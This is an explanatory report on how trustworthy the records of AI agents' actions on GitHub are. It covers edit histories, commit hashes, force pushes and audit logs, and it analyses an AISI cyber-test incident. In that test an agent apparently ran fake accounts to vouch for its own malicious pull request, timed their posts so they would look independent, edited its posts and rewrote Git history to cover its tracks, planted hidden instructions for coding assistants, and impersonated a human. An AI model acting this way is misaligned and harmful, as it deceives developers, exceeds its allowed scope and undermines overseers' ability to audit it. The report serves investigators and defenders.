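# Tamper-evident records of what AI agents did on external platforms

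## What makes a record of an agent's actions trustworthy?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps and with little or no human direction. Agents increasingly act on external platforms, which are online services that the agent's operator does not run, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. They post comments, push code and open accounts there, and can later edit or delete much of it. People who investigate afterwards, such as a security team or the owner of a project the agent interfered with, were normally not watching and have only the records. A tamper-evident record is built so that investigators can detect later changes to it. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that how far anyone can trust such a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

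### One comment and the records it leaves

Suppose a small firm sets an agent to fix a bug in an open-source project on GitHub. The project's files and their history are stored in a repository. The agent saves its fix as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files with an ID, an author's name and a time. It then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers accept the change, with its own discussion thread. When a maintainer asks in the thread whether the tests pass, the agent has run only half of them.

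The model takes in the question and produces a tool call, a structured request to post the words "All tests pass". The model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider may keep a copy of its input and output. A program called the harness passes messages to the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the transcript, a record of the run that contains the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and sometimes its reasoning. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the transcript in all of them.

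The harness sends the comment to GitHub with an access token, a string that serves in place of a password. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, a successful request returns the code 201 and a record containing the comment's ID number, its text, the account that posted it, and the times it was created and last updated. The emails that GitHub sends to people following the thread also contain the text, according to GitHub's *Configuring notifications*. If the project's owners have set up a webhook, an automatic message to a server of their own, GitHub can report the event there too. GH Archive, a project that records GitHub's public timeline, stores public events, including comments, in hourly files that anyone can download.

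An hour later the maintainer runs the tests, sees failures and complains. The agent sends another request, which changes the comment to "The tests I ran pass". GitHub changes the comment's update time and keeps the earlier wording in its edit history. Anyone with read access to the repository can open that history, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. The agent could also have deleted the comment, because the same write permission covers posting, editing and deletion.

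| Record | Who writes it | Who keeps it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model call | Model provider | Model provider | The text the model received and the tool call it produced |
| Transcript | Harness | The firm | Messages, tool calls, GitHub's reply |
| Commit | Git, on the agent's machine | The firm and GitHub | The code change, an author's name, a time |
| Comment and edit history | GitHub | GitHub | Current and earlier wording, account, times |
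| Notification email | GitHub | Each recipient's mail service | The wording at the moment of sending |
| Webhook message | GitHub | The project's own server | The event as GitHub reported it |
| Hourly archive file | GH Archive, from GitHub's public events | GH Archive and anyone with a copy | The public event |

Different parties keep the email, the webhook message and the archive file, but all three come from GitHub's record of the event. They are good evidence of whether the comment was changed later, because a copy that reached a mailbox at 14:02 stays the same when the agent edits the comment at 15:10. They don't help an investigator who doubts GitHub's original record.

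The investigator needs a second writer to address that doubt, meaning a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao and colleagues give a teaching example in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log records a permission. The firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, logged at 10:02:11 that a person approved this recipient and this attachment. The mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with a matching fingerprint of the attachment. The agreement among the three entries is stronger evidence because the agent wrote only one of them. In the case of the comment, GitHub and the model provider both keep records separate from the harness's. The provider's record can show only that the model output a request to post the comment, not that the comment appeared.

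### Hashes, signatures and tamper-evidence

The fingerprint in that example is a hash, a short string that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. Git, the version-tracking program that GitHub is built on, names everything it stores by its hash. In an example from its manual, a file containing "version 1" gets a 40-character name beginning 83baae, and the same file with "version 2" gets one beginning 1f7a7a. Each commit contains the hash of the project's files at that moment and the hash of the previous commit, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one.

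A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to the definitions collected in the *digital signature* entry of NIST, the US standards institute, a properly implemented signature provides authentication of the data's origin, assurance that the data has not changed, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. These guarantees concern the key, so a thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures that pass every check.

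Git users can also replace a branch's history with an ordinary command, the force push, which "overwrites the remote repository with local changes", according to GitHub's glossary. If the agent force-pushes a cleaned-up version of its fix, the branch will list new, internally consistent commits with new IDs. A maintainer who saved the old ID can detect the change immediately by comparing it with the new one, but might otherwise miss it. The saved ID works as a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of a log's whole state at one moment. It is useful as evidence because someone other than the log's keeper holds it.

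A tamper-evident record makes changes detectable, whereas a tamper-proof record would prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) set out to guarantee detection because they considered it impractical to prevent a dishonest keeper from altering or destroying the records in its custody. Detection requires somebody to check the log. If a dishonest keeper knows that no one will audit a new entry, it can alter that entry undetected, and by Crosby and Wallach's definition the log is then not tamper-evident, whatever cryptography it uses.

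Vendors tend not to distinguish "tamper-proof" from "tamper-evident". Zhao and colleagues list "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make about their agents, and they say that no evidence could establish the tamper-proof part. They compare the claim with a draft internet standard on agent identity, which requires only that audit records be tamper-evident.

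### Integrity, completeness, attribution and truth

A record can mislead even if nobody has altered it. Its trustworthiness depends on four properties, and it can have any three of them without the fourth.

Integrity means that recorded entries have not changed since someone wrote them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, describes the goal as a log in which no party can modify, delete or reorder entries without detection. A harmless edit can break integrity. Suppose an engineer at the firm blanks out an access token in the transcript before sending the file to the maintainers. The file still contains every action, correctly described and under the right name, but it no longer matches the hash taken when the run ended. The maintainers cannot tell from the mismatch whether the firm removed a token or an embarrassing sentence.

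A complete record covers every relevant action. If the agent posted two comments and the transcript shows only one, the record is incomplete, even if that entry is accurate and unaltered. Actions can go unrecorded without any malice. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sends several calls at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the transcript looks like an orderly run.

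Cryptographic protection of the entries does not fix this, as Zhao and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In a second possible history, it also sends *c* without permission and leaves *c* out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, including its signatures and hashes, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. Such a rule therefore cannot certify that *c* never happened. One authenticated entry can establish that an agent did something, but showing that it did nothing else requires evidence that the log includes every action.

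Papers disagree on whether tamper-evidence should include completeness. The definition in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) requires that gaps be detectable, along with modifications and deletions. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes completeness an explicit non-goal, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating systems of many agents, takes a middle position. It numbers the entries on each communication channel so that a missing number raises an alarm, and it claims completeness only relative to that channel. Much of the disagreement is over which kind of gap each paper means. Numbering exposes the removal of an entry, but not an action that took another route and was never numbered.

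Attribution means that the record identifies who acted. Suppose an employee of the firm sometimes posts from the account the agent uses. GitHub's entry correctly shows that this account posted these words at 14:02. Even if the entry is unaltered and no post is missing, a reader still cannot tell whether the agent or the employee wrote them. Zhao and colleagues include the same difficulty in their email example, where the gateway shows a fourth message that the agent's signed log lacks. Because the account is shared, a person may have sent that message. Software that acts in a user's name adds to the problem, because GitHub displays its actions as the user's own, carried out via an application. Commits are even weaker evidence of who acted, because Git copies the author's name from settings that the user types in.

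An entry is true if it describes what happened. GitHub can refuse a comment, for example by returning code 422 when it judges that someone is spamming the service. A carelessly written harness might log "comment posted" when it sends the request, before GitHub responds. If GitHub then refuses the comment, the entry is false, even though nobody altered it, it names the right agent and no action is missing from the log. Dai and colleagues deliberately made a harness called aider write false records as it ran. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. They had given aider's record a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

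An entry can be true even when the comment it records is false. "All tests pass" was false when the agent posted it, but GitHub's entry correctly records that the account posted those words. A maintainer who wants to show that the agent misled the project depends on that entry.

### Four kinds of record and four levels of access

Four kinds of record could provide these properties. The edit history is the platform's own record of earlier versions of a post, comment or page. An append-only log lets its keeper add entries, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. A signed action carries a digital signature that ties it to a key, and through the key to an agent, a person or a service. Signed provenance is the general term for this. The transcript is the agent-side record that the harness writes.

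An agent that wants to hide something will attack whichever of these four properties it can reach, so a fair comparison has to fix how much the agent controls. This report uses the same four access levels for every comparison and identifies which properties an investigator could still check at each level.

1. **Its own posts.** The agent can edit or delete what it posted itself, as when it reworded the comment about the tests. An agent under evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2026: according to AISI's *Incident Report*, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless after someone challenged its pull request in public.
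2. **Several accounts, or a repository's administration.** The agent can open a second account and have it confirm in the thread that the tests pass; the agent in the AISI case created multiple fake identities to press a maintainer. With administrative rights over a repository, it could lift the protection that blocks force pushes to the main branch and then replace the branch's history.
3. **The machine and keys that write its logs.** The agent can run commands on the computer where the harness saves the transcript and where the signing key sits. It could delete a line and sign the shortened file. Crosby and Wallach had human insiders of this sort in mind, people with enough access to subvert the logging system itself. *HANSARD* has a similar adversary, a "colluding recorder" with a hold on some of the logging machinery, who can leave entries out, shuffle them or invent new ones.
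4. **The party that keeps the outside record.** The agent has the password to the project's webhook server, or the people who run an outside archive cooperate with it. Formal arguments usually exclude this by assumption. Crosby and Wallach require at least one incorruptible auditor, and the proofs by Zhao and colleagues require a second writer that records accurately and lies beyond the audited party's control. *HANSARD* adds an adversary who needs no break-in and simply waits until the keeper's retention period runs out.

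The levels rank how far the agent's control extends, and an agent can reach a higher level without passing through the lower ones. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may be able from the start to write to the folder that holds its own transcript, which puts it at level 3 for that record. On GitHub, the same agent has a single account and can change only its own comments.

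## What have agents done to the public traces of their own actions?

The agent in the AISI case had access levels 1 and 2, meaning it could edit its own posts and control more than one account. It used both abilities on a real open-source project whose developers were not involved in the test.

### The test

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the network. Pignati (2026) explains in *Not an Isolated Case* that the agent started inside the target network in the easier range but had to break into it first in the harder one.

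AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. No agent escaped from its test environment, since AISI had deliberately left it open to the internet.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. Mythos 5, Anthropic's invitation-only model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The count of 19 is harder to interpret because one agent took most of the actions while pursuing a single plan.

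AISI had also made the task harder by mistake. It gave some agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, which put the intended entry route out of bounds. That may have pushed them to improvise, but AISI found that agents with the necessary instructions sometimes overstepped too.

### The pull request

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, a summary of AISI's technical report. The agent searched the public web for words from the test's fictional scenario and found myNetwork, a real network-scanning program on GitHub. The developer's email address happened to use a domain that the agent had already seen in records inside the simulated network, which strengthened the false lead. The agent concluded that a machine in the test would automatically install the project's next release, so it could reach its target by getting code accepted into myNetwork.

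The agent used the account name miraholt31 to open a pull request that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malicious code. It wrote to two developers under invented names. It also left a message in the style of an automated bot, telling whatever AI agent might read it next that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged, although nobody had approved it.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, then warned on the project's page that the pull request contained malware. The agent replied through miraholt31 that nothing in its code downloaded or executed anything. A second account, lbrandt-dev, joined the thread as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and vouched for the code, claiming to have reviewed it herself. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post this endorsement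 a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". miraholt31 then thanked lbrandt-dev for the independent verification.

When Demir held firm, the agent changed the evidence by editing earlier posts and rewriting its Git history, Gooding writes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that it replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accident. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), its excuse was that the code was left over from private testing. The agent also considered continuing under a new identity. The project's developer closed the pull request for security reasons.

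Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5*, a short and thinly sourced bulletin, is the only source to specify that the agent replaced the history with a force push. This is plausible, because a force push is the usual way to replace a branch already on GitHub. If the bulletin is right, a reader who arrived later would have needed an old commit ID or a saved copy to notice the change.

The edits and the rewritten branch altered the public record. The second account misled readers even though GitHub's record of it was accurate. An account with that name did post those words, but readers thought the two accounts belonged to different actors. An edit history can show that a comment was reworded, but not that the same agent wrote both sides of a friendly exchange.

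### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

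Over the following days AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. It then checked older evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. By the time of iTnews' report, it had scanned around 40,000 earlier transcripts containing nearly four million messages.

The alert alone showed the team only that data was leaving by an unusual route. With the transcript, the team could connect that traffic to a particular pull request and to both accounts that defended it. AISI reported no attempt by any agent to attack AISI's own systems, so there is no sign that this agent tampered with its transcript. The harness recorded how the agent concealed things from people on GitHub.

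Luck played a large part in that first alert. Internet access was open, so an agent that reached GitHub over an ordinary connection would not have triggered a Tor alert. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring, which caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed to track the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It has since said it is building such monitoring.

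Two other disclosures from the same summer, which the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares with the AISI case, show how much detection depends on someone looking for evidence. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found that its models had reached the live systems of three organisations, in the earliest case in April. None of the three had noticed. The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for months, but it did not help the organisations until Anthropic read them. In the other case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI attributed it to its own agents.

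### What an outsider on GitHub could see

Demir had no transcript, but he could see the proposed code, the discussion and the accounts taking part, which was enough to judge the code. He ran it in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and concluded that his warning had been correct.

In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir said that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He assumed he was dealing with a human hacker and learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. Nothing he described seeing on GitHub linked the two accounts to each other, to an AI model or to a British government laboratory.

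Other traces were hard to see or were never public. The agent hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a GitHub bug report, using a type of comment that does not appear on the page. Programs that fetch the report through GitHub's API do receive the comment, so a maintainer's coding assistant could read instructions that the maintainer would not see in a browser. The agent also sent five file transfers under false names, two of them with malicious contents. The recipients and the transfer service held the evidence of these transfers, and AISI could not establish whether anyone had opened them.

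Attribution was harder still in some of the other runs. One Mythos 5 agent left the access token for its GitHub account in a public file. Agents in separate runs, which AISI had meant to keep isolated, found the token and took control of the account. They used a shared repository as a message board, and one of them wrote ground rules for the rest, such as not using up the account's shared request limit. GitHub showed all of this activity under one account. An investigator would need to match the account's actions against the transcripts of several runs to work out which agent did what.

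GitHub eventually suspended that account, and Mythos 5 appealed, posing as a human. The agent was trying to mislead the company that kept the outside record, but the appeal gave it no control over GitHub's logs.

The run involving GPT-5.6 Sol left traces in more places, because the agent registered accounts with six companies that provide internet addresses or route traffic to private machines. An outsider reconstructing the run would have had to know that these accounts belonged together, then obtain records from each company.

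### The cost of cleaning up

AISI told GitHub about the malicious activity before publishing its account on 4 August. The two organisations removed artefacts the agents had left behind and notified the users the model had contacted. GitHub also suspended the fake personas.

There were good reasons to do this quickly. Malicious files and hidden instructions to coding assistants remain dangerous after the agent that posted them has stopped. In the test, later agents had already found and reused the accounts and files of earlier ones.

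However, once GitHub takes down an artefact to protect users, the public can no longer use it to check what happened, just as if the agent had deleted it to protect itself. AISI's first report also withheld the names of the people and the project, which protected them but made its account harder to check. For about two weeks, outsiders depended largely on AISI's version of the exchange.

Reuters then identified Demir and myNetwork, and corroborated his story with archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. Those copies let outsiders check the story without the malware having to stay online. They don't show the agent's private planning, so the public still relies on AISI for that.

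Reports differ on the order of events. Pignati writes that the second account vouched for the code at the outset and that the maintainer made the public accusation. Reuters and SC Media attribute the warning to Demir and say the endorsement came after it, which matches the diagram from AISI's report that Willison reproduces. Reuters' version deserves more weight because its reporters checked the archived messages. Surviving copies matter here because readers may not be able to open the original thread to check.

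In its public post, AISI does not list the artefacts it removed or explain what copies it and GitHub kept. Investigators could reduce this loss of evidence by saving a dated copy of each item and publishing the copy's hash before taking the item down. A reviewer could later check the copy against the hash. Investigators would also need to publish an inventory of what they removed, since the hashes cover only the items they saved.

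Lowenstein Sandler notes that investigators usually treat a repository's history as something the conduct under review left behind, but here the agent was still rewriting it after being challenged. The firm advises organisations to ask whether an agent needs write access to systems that may later supply evidence, and to keep independent, immutable logs if it does. Restricting write access is hard on GitHub, where an agent allowed to comment can also edit and delete its comments, so organisations there have to rely mainly on the independent logs.

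### Did the agent know the people were real?

In August AISI could not say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Pignati goes further than AISI and reads the reasoning as showing that the agent correctly recognised its targets as real and carried on regardless.

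The reasoning is also an imperfect record. AISI received only the provider's summaries of it, which it cautioned might be less faithful than the original. Summarising also happened within the run, because long-running agents periodically condense their earlier work to save space. Pignati reports AISI's warning that this can remove expressions of doubt. A suspicion that someone might be a real person can become, a few steps later, a statement that the person is simulated.

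AISI returned to the question in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation, observed what the model did and asked it about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper also includes a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, which measures whether a model given a security challenge will attack the software of people unconnected with it.

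These experiments weaken the defence that the agent deceived people only because it sincerely took them for characters in a test. A model that attacks even when it acknowledges real harm may be giving the "simulation" explanation without relying on it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The experiments do not establish what the agent believed at each moment in July.

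The edits and the record of the planned timing for the second account support the finding that the agent tried to mislead the people in the thread. They are much weaker evidence that it meant to hide anything from AISI, whose records contained its plans.

AISI also said in August that it intended to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review whose scope the two were still deciding. On 25 November, AISI's blog index (2026) listed follow-up work on evaluation security and on the model's alignment, but no METR review of this incident. By then, METR (2026) had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The two detailed alignment analyses of the AISI case, both dated 23 October, came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model.

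## What remains on a platform after comments, commits and accounts are changed?

Reuters could check the exchange over myNetwork because copies of the messages and emails had survived. An investigator without such copies has to start with what remains on GitHub. What remains depends on whether the agent changed a comment, an account or a commit, because GitHub stores each differently and lets different people remove it.

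### Comments

When the agent in the earlier example changed "All tests pass" to "The tests I ran pass", GitHub kept the first wording in the comment's edit history. According to GitHub, the agent, as the comment's author, can delete that wording from the history, and so can anyone with write access to the repository. The history would still show who made the edit and when.

This feature is meant for removing sensitive information, such as a password someone pasted by accident. GitHub's listed steps don't include approval by a second person. A maintainer who opens the history afterwards can tell that the account reworded its comment at 15:10 and that an earlier version is missing, but not whether the missing text was a false statement about the tests or a leaked password.

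People with write access can also edit other people's comments. GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments* advises moderators who do this to note where they removed something, and the edit history shows who made each edit and when. A quotation from a GitHub thread is therefore weak evidence of what the named author wrote until someone has checked who last edited the comment.

Deleting the whole comment removes its text and edit history from the thread. GitHub marks the deletion in the thread's timeline, but only people with write access can see who deleted the comment. If an organisation owns the repository, the organisation's audit log, a private record of what members and apps did, also records the deletion. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for a deleted comment, including the account, the repository and the time, but none for the text. The organisation's owners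 can therefore establish that the agent's account deleted a comment at 15:10, but they need a notification email or another outside copy to learn what the comment said.

### Accounts

Deleting an account removes the repositories it owns, according to GitHub's *About moving your work to an organization*. The account's comments, issues and pull requests in other people's repositories remain, but GitHub reassigns them to a placeholder user named "ghost".

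All deleted accounts share the ghost placeholder. If the agent in the AISI case had deleted both of its accounts, the thread would have shown ghost as both the author of the code and the account vouching for it. Readers could still have read the comments, but could not have told from the names how many accounts took part. GitHub's *Personal account reference* says that GitHub also moves an account's comments to ghost and unlinks its commits when a user converts it from a personal account into an organisation.

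Commits keep the email address that their author entered in Git. In *You cannot delete your contributions, but it makes sense for this service*, Dr_Jeff quotes an undated passage from GitHub's privacy statement, which says this address "will always be associated with your commits in the Git system". The account that GitHub displays beside a commit can change, though. Deleting an account frees its email address, and anyone who later links that address to a new account also connects the old commits to that account. Investigators should therefore record the address inside the commit as well as the profile on the page.

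After an account is renamed, anyone can take the old name immediately, according to GitHub's *Username changes*, whereas a deleted account's name becomes available after 90 days. Links to the old profile stop working, and GitHub's *Username reference* adds that mentions of the old name don't redirect. A warning that a user posted malware could later point to a stranger who took the name. GitHub's numeric account ID survives renaming and appears in audit logs, so it is the safer identifier to record. Renaming can also remove the "Verified" mark from some signed commits, so a missing mark is not in itself a sign of tampering.

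It is less clear what happens when GitHub suspends an account. In *Document what happens to issues / PRs / comments / etc*, a request for better documentation, 0xdevalias reported that several issues in a public project had begun returning "not found" errors, as had their author's profile. This is one user's observation, but it suggests that suspending an account can hide text that deleting it would have left visible under the ghost name.

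GitHub records more about an action than it shows publicly. An audit log can include the country the action came from, an identifier for the access token and, optionally, an IP address. These details could link two accounts that look unrelated in a thread. An outside developer such as Demir can't see them, and an organisation can see them only for events in its own log.

### Three commits and their names

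Along with the hash of the project's files and the name of the previous commit, or parent, the text that Git hashes to name a commit includes the author's and committer's details, the dates and the message. If H is the hash function, the names of three successive commits are:

N₁ = H(files₁, no parent, details₁)

N₂ = H(files₂, N₁, details₂)

N₃ = H(files₃, N₂, details₃)

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in its first commit. In the second, it adds a help page and a script that uploads the user's settings, but doesn't mention the script. In the third, it deletes the script and corrects a typo. It then rewrites the history so that the script never appears. The commit names below are invented and shortened from the usual 40 characters.

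| Commit | Original history | Rewritten history |
|---|---|---|
| First | a1: fixes the bug | a1: fixes the bug |
| Second | b2, parent a1: adds the help page and the script | b7, parent a1: adds the help page |
| Third | c3, parent b2: deletes the script, corrects the error | c9, parent b7: corrects the error |

Both histories end with the same files, but the third commit gets a new name because its parent's name changed. The first commit keeps its name because nothing before or inside it changed.

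A newcomer who downloads the rewritten project and recomputes every hash will find nothing wrong. Someone who wrote down b2 or c3 before the rewrite can see that the branch no longer contains it. Saving the final files would not have helped, nor would saving the name a1, which appears in both histories. A saved name doesn't reveal what the agent removed, but an investigator can use it to authenticate a copy from any source. If a stranger supplies the old third commit, its hash must be c3. That commit lists b2 as its parent, so the investigator can then check the second commit in the same way.

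Developers who work on a project normally have a clone, a full local copy that includes the names of old commits. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists this as a drawback for people trying to erase a secret, because "clueful users with an existing clone will notice the history divergence". An agent trying to hide a script faces the same difficulty if someone made a clone in time.

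### What a force push leaves behind

GitHub makes a force push easier to notice than Git does on its own. When someone force-pushes a pull request's branch, GitHub adds a line to the discussion with the shortened IDs of the old and new commits, so a maintainer may find the old ID there without having saved it.

Each repository also has an activity view, which lists pushes, force pushes, merges and branch deletions, and shows which logged-in user made each one, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. Anyone with read access can open the view and compare the files before and after each change. GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023) explains that people previously had to contact GitHub's support staff to see the pushes to a repository. However, outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository on GitHub,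 and the fork's activity view disappears if they delete it.

The old commits usually stay on GitHub too. GitHub warns that after a force push they may remain accessible through clones, forks, pull requests and pages that show a commit by its hash. The security researcher Brizinov tested this across public repositories in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. He searched GH Archive for pushes that moved a branch but added no commits, a sign that someone had reset it to an earlier state. Each event included the hash of the commit the branch had pointed to before the push, and he used that hash to fetch the old commit. One such commit was still available after ten years.

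Brizinov scanned these events from 2020 onwards and found thousands of passwords and access tokens that still worked. One token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project. GitHub also accepted the first four characters of a hash in place of the full hash. There are only 65,536 (16⁴) possible combinations, so a program could try them all.

He concluded that GitHub keeps such commits "from what we can tell, forever", but a case from July 2025 shows a limit. An attacker using the account lkmanka58 had planted malicious instructions in Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. After someone deleted the tag, or label, that pointed to the attacker's code, a security blogger (mbgsec, 2025) could still read it using commit names from GH Archive. Once the account and its repositories disappeared, GH Archive still listed three pushes to one of the repositories,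 but nobody could open the code. The blogger knew what it contained only because he had read it the day before.

The difference may come from how GitHub stores forks. McCarthy (2025) explains that a repository and its forks belong to one network, so deleting a fork deletes only a pointer. Code that an agent pushed to a fork of myNetwork could therefore remain available after the fork is deleted. When an independent repository with no forks is deleted, its network has no other repository to keep its commits available.

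GitHub can also remove old commits deliberately. Its guide for companies that run GitHub on their own servers describes how an administrator deletes the pull requests that refer to a commit, removes the unreferenced data and clears the cached pages. Any remaining reference, even in a fork, prevents the removal. An agent with an ordinary account can't do any of this, so it would have to persuade an administrator or, on the public site, GitHub's staff.

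### Authors, dates and the Copilot Autofix dispute

A matching hash proves that a commit's text is unchanged, but that text may contain a false name or date. A user can freely set a commit's author name, email address and date. GitHub matches the email address to an account, so a commit can appear beside the name of a person who never saw it. The activity view is better evidence of who pushed the commit and when, because GitHub records the logged-in user and uses its own clock.

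Attackers can also imitate commit messages. In the Amazon Q case, one of the attacker's commits had the same message as a commit by a developer named atonaamz, although the two commits changed different files. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* left open whether atonaamz was an uninvolved developer whose work the attacker used as cover.

A dispute in 2026 concerned a commit's co-author line, which Git also treats as plain text. The security company Wiz found a serious flaw in a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a data-storage company. The commit that brought the flaw into the main branch listed Copilot Autofix, GitHub's AI tool for repairing code, as a co-author. Wiz announced that an AI had written the flaw.

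According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*, reporters at The Hacker News then read the separate commits in the pull request. Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe code was in a commit dated 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributed to a Snowflake engineer. The project had used a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit and lists their co-authors at the bottom of its message. The line naming Copilot as a co-author therefore showed only that the tool had taken part in the pull request.

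Commit dates can mislead in the same way. The flaw was live for only five days before Snowflake fixed it on 23 June 2026, so the code apparently reached the main branch some ten months after the date on the engineer's commit. Anyone who used the commit date as the start of the danger would have placed it that much too early.

After an internal review, GitHub said that a human wrote the contributions behind the flaw and that Copilot Autofix neither wrote nor reviewed them. Wiz withdrew its claim that Copilot wrote the code, but still said Copilot had checked the merged pull request and missed the flaw. It also said it was unclear whether the engineer had used AI. The public commits are enough to reject Wiz's original claim about who wrote the code, but not to determine whether Copilot reviewed it. The Next Web points out that only GitHub holds the logs that could settle that question.

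GitHub's Copilot coding agent appears as the author of its own commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Each commit message also links to the log of the agent's session. Another agent could copy that link into its own commit message, so an investigator has to open the log and check that it describes the same change.

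### The organisation's audit log

Audit logs hold some information that the public pages lack. An organisation's log covers 180 days and only the organisation's owners can open it, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. It records comment edits and deletions, changes to webhooks and branch protection rules, and many administrative actions. Owners can export it as a file, with limits of 100 megabytes or ten minutes of processing.

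The log retains Git activity, such as pushes, clones and downloads of new changes, for only seven days. The fields listed for a push identify the account and repository but don't include a commit hash, so the entry alone can't show which code was pushed. Exports of Git activity also omit anything done through a web browser or GitHub's API. If a maintainer merges an agent's pull request in the browser, the resulting push to the main branch won't be in the export, and an investigator who assumes the export is complete could miss when the code entered the project.

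Owners can preserve more of the record if they prepare in advance. Larger customers can stream their logs to a system outside GitHub as events happen, and any project can set up a webhook. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, enterprise logs for GitHub's own AI agents include a field that marks the actor as an agent, a session ID and the name of the person who started the work. A preview feature also lets some enterprises stream the text of requests to Copilot and its responses, though it cuts off very long entries. None of this identifies an outside agent that logs in through an ordinary account, so GitHub would have recorded miraholt31 like any other user.

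In February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to wipe much of the repository of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. The public could see that files were gone, but not how they had been removed. In *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, Robert first guessed that the project's owner, Aqua Security, had removed them during maintenance or while responding to an incident. The public learned the cause only when Trivy's lead maintainer published a timeline built from GitHub's audit logs, which traced the activity to the token. By then, GitHub had deleted the account behind a suspicious pull request from the start of the attack.

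Audit log entries don't always appear immediately. On 7 October 2025, a fault delayed new entries for about four hours, according to an incident notice from GitHub (2025). A missing entry soon after a suspected action is therefore poor evidence that the action didn't happen.

### Copies outside GitHub

Outsiders who can't read the audit log depend on copies others made earlier. Three public archives cover different parts of GitHub. GH Archive collects events, the non-profit Software Heritage collects source code and its history, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages.

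| Archive | What it captures | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH Archive | Public events, including the text of new comments and the commit names in a push | Hourly files | The code itself, private activity, some events |
| Software Heritage | Files, commits and the positions of branches | At its next visit, or when someone requests a copy | Discussions, and commits that came and went between visits |
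| Wayback Machine | A page as it looked at one moment | When its crawler visits or someone saves the page | Most pages, and content that loads only after a click, such as an edit history |

GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024) announced that from January 2025 its public event feed would go back 30 days instead of 90. Older events now have to come from someone who saved them, so GH Archive has become more important.

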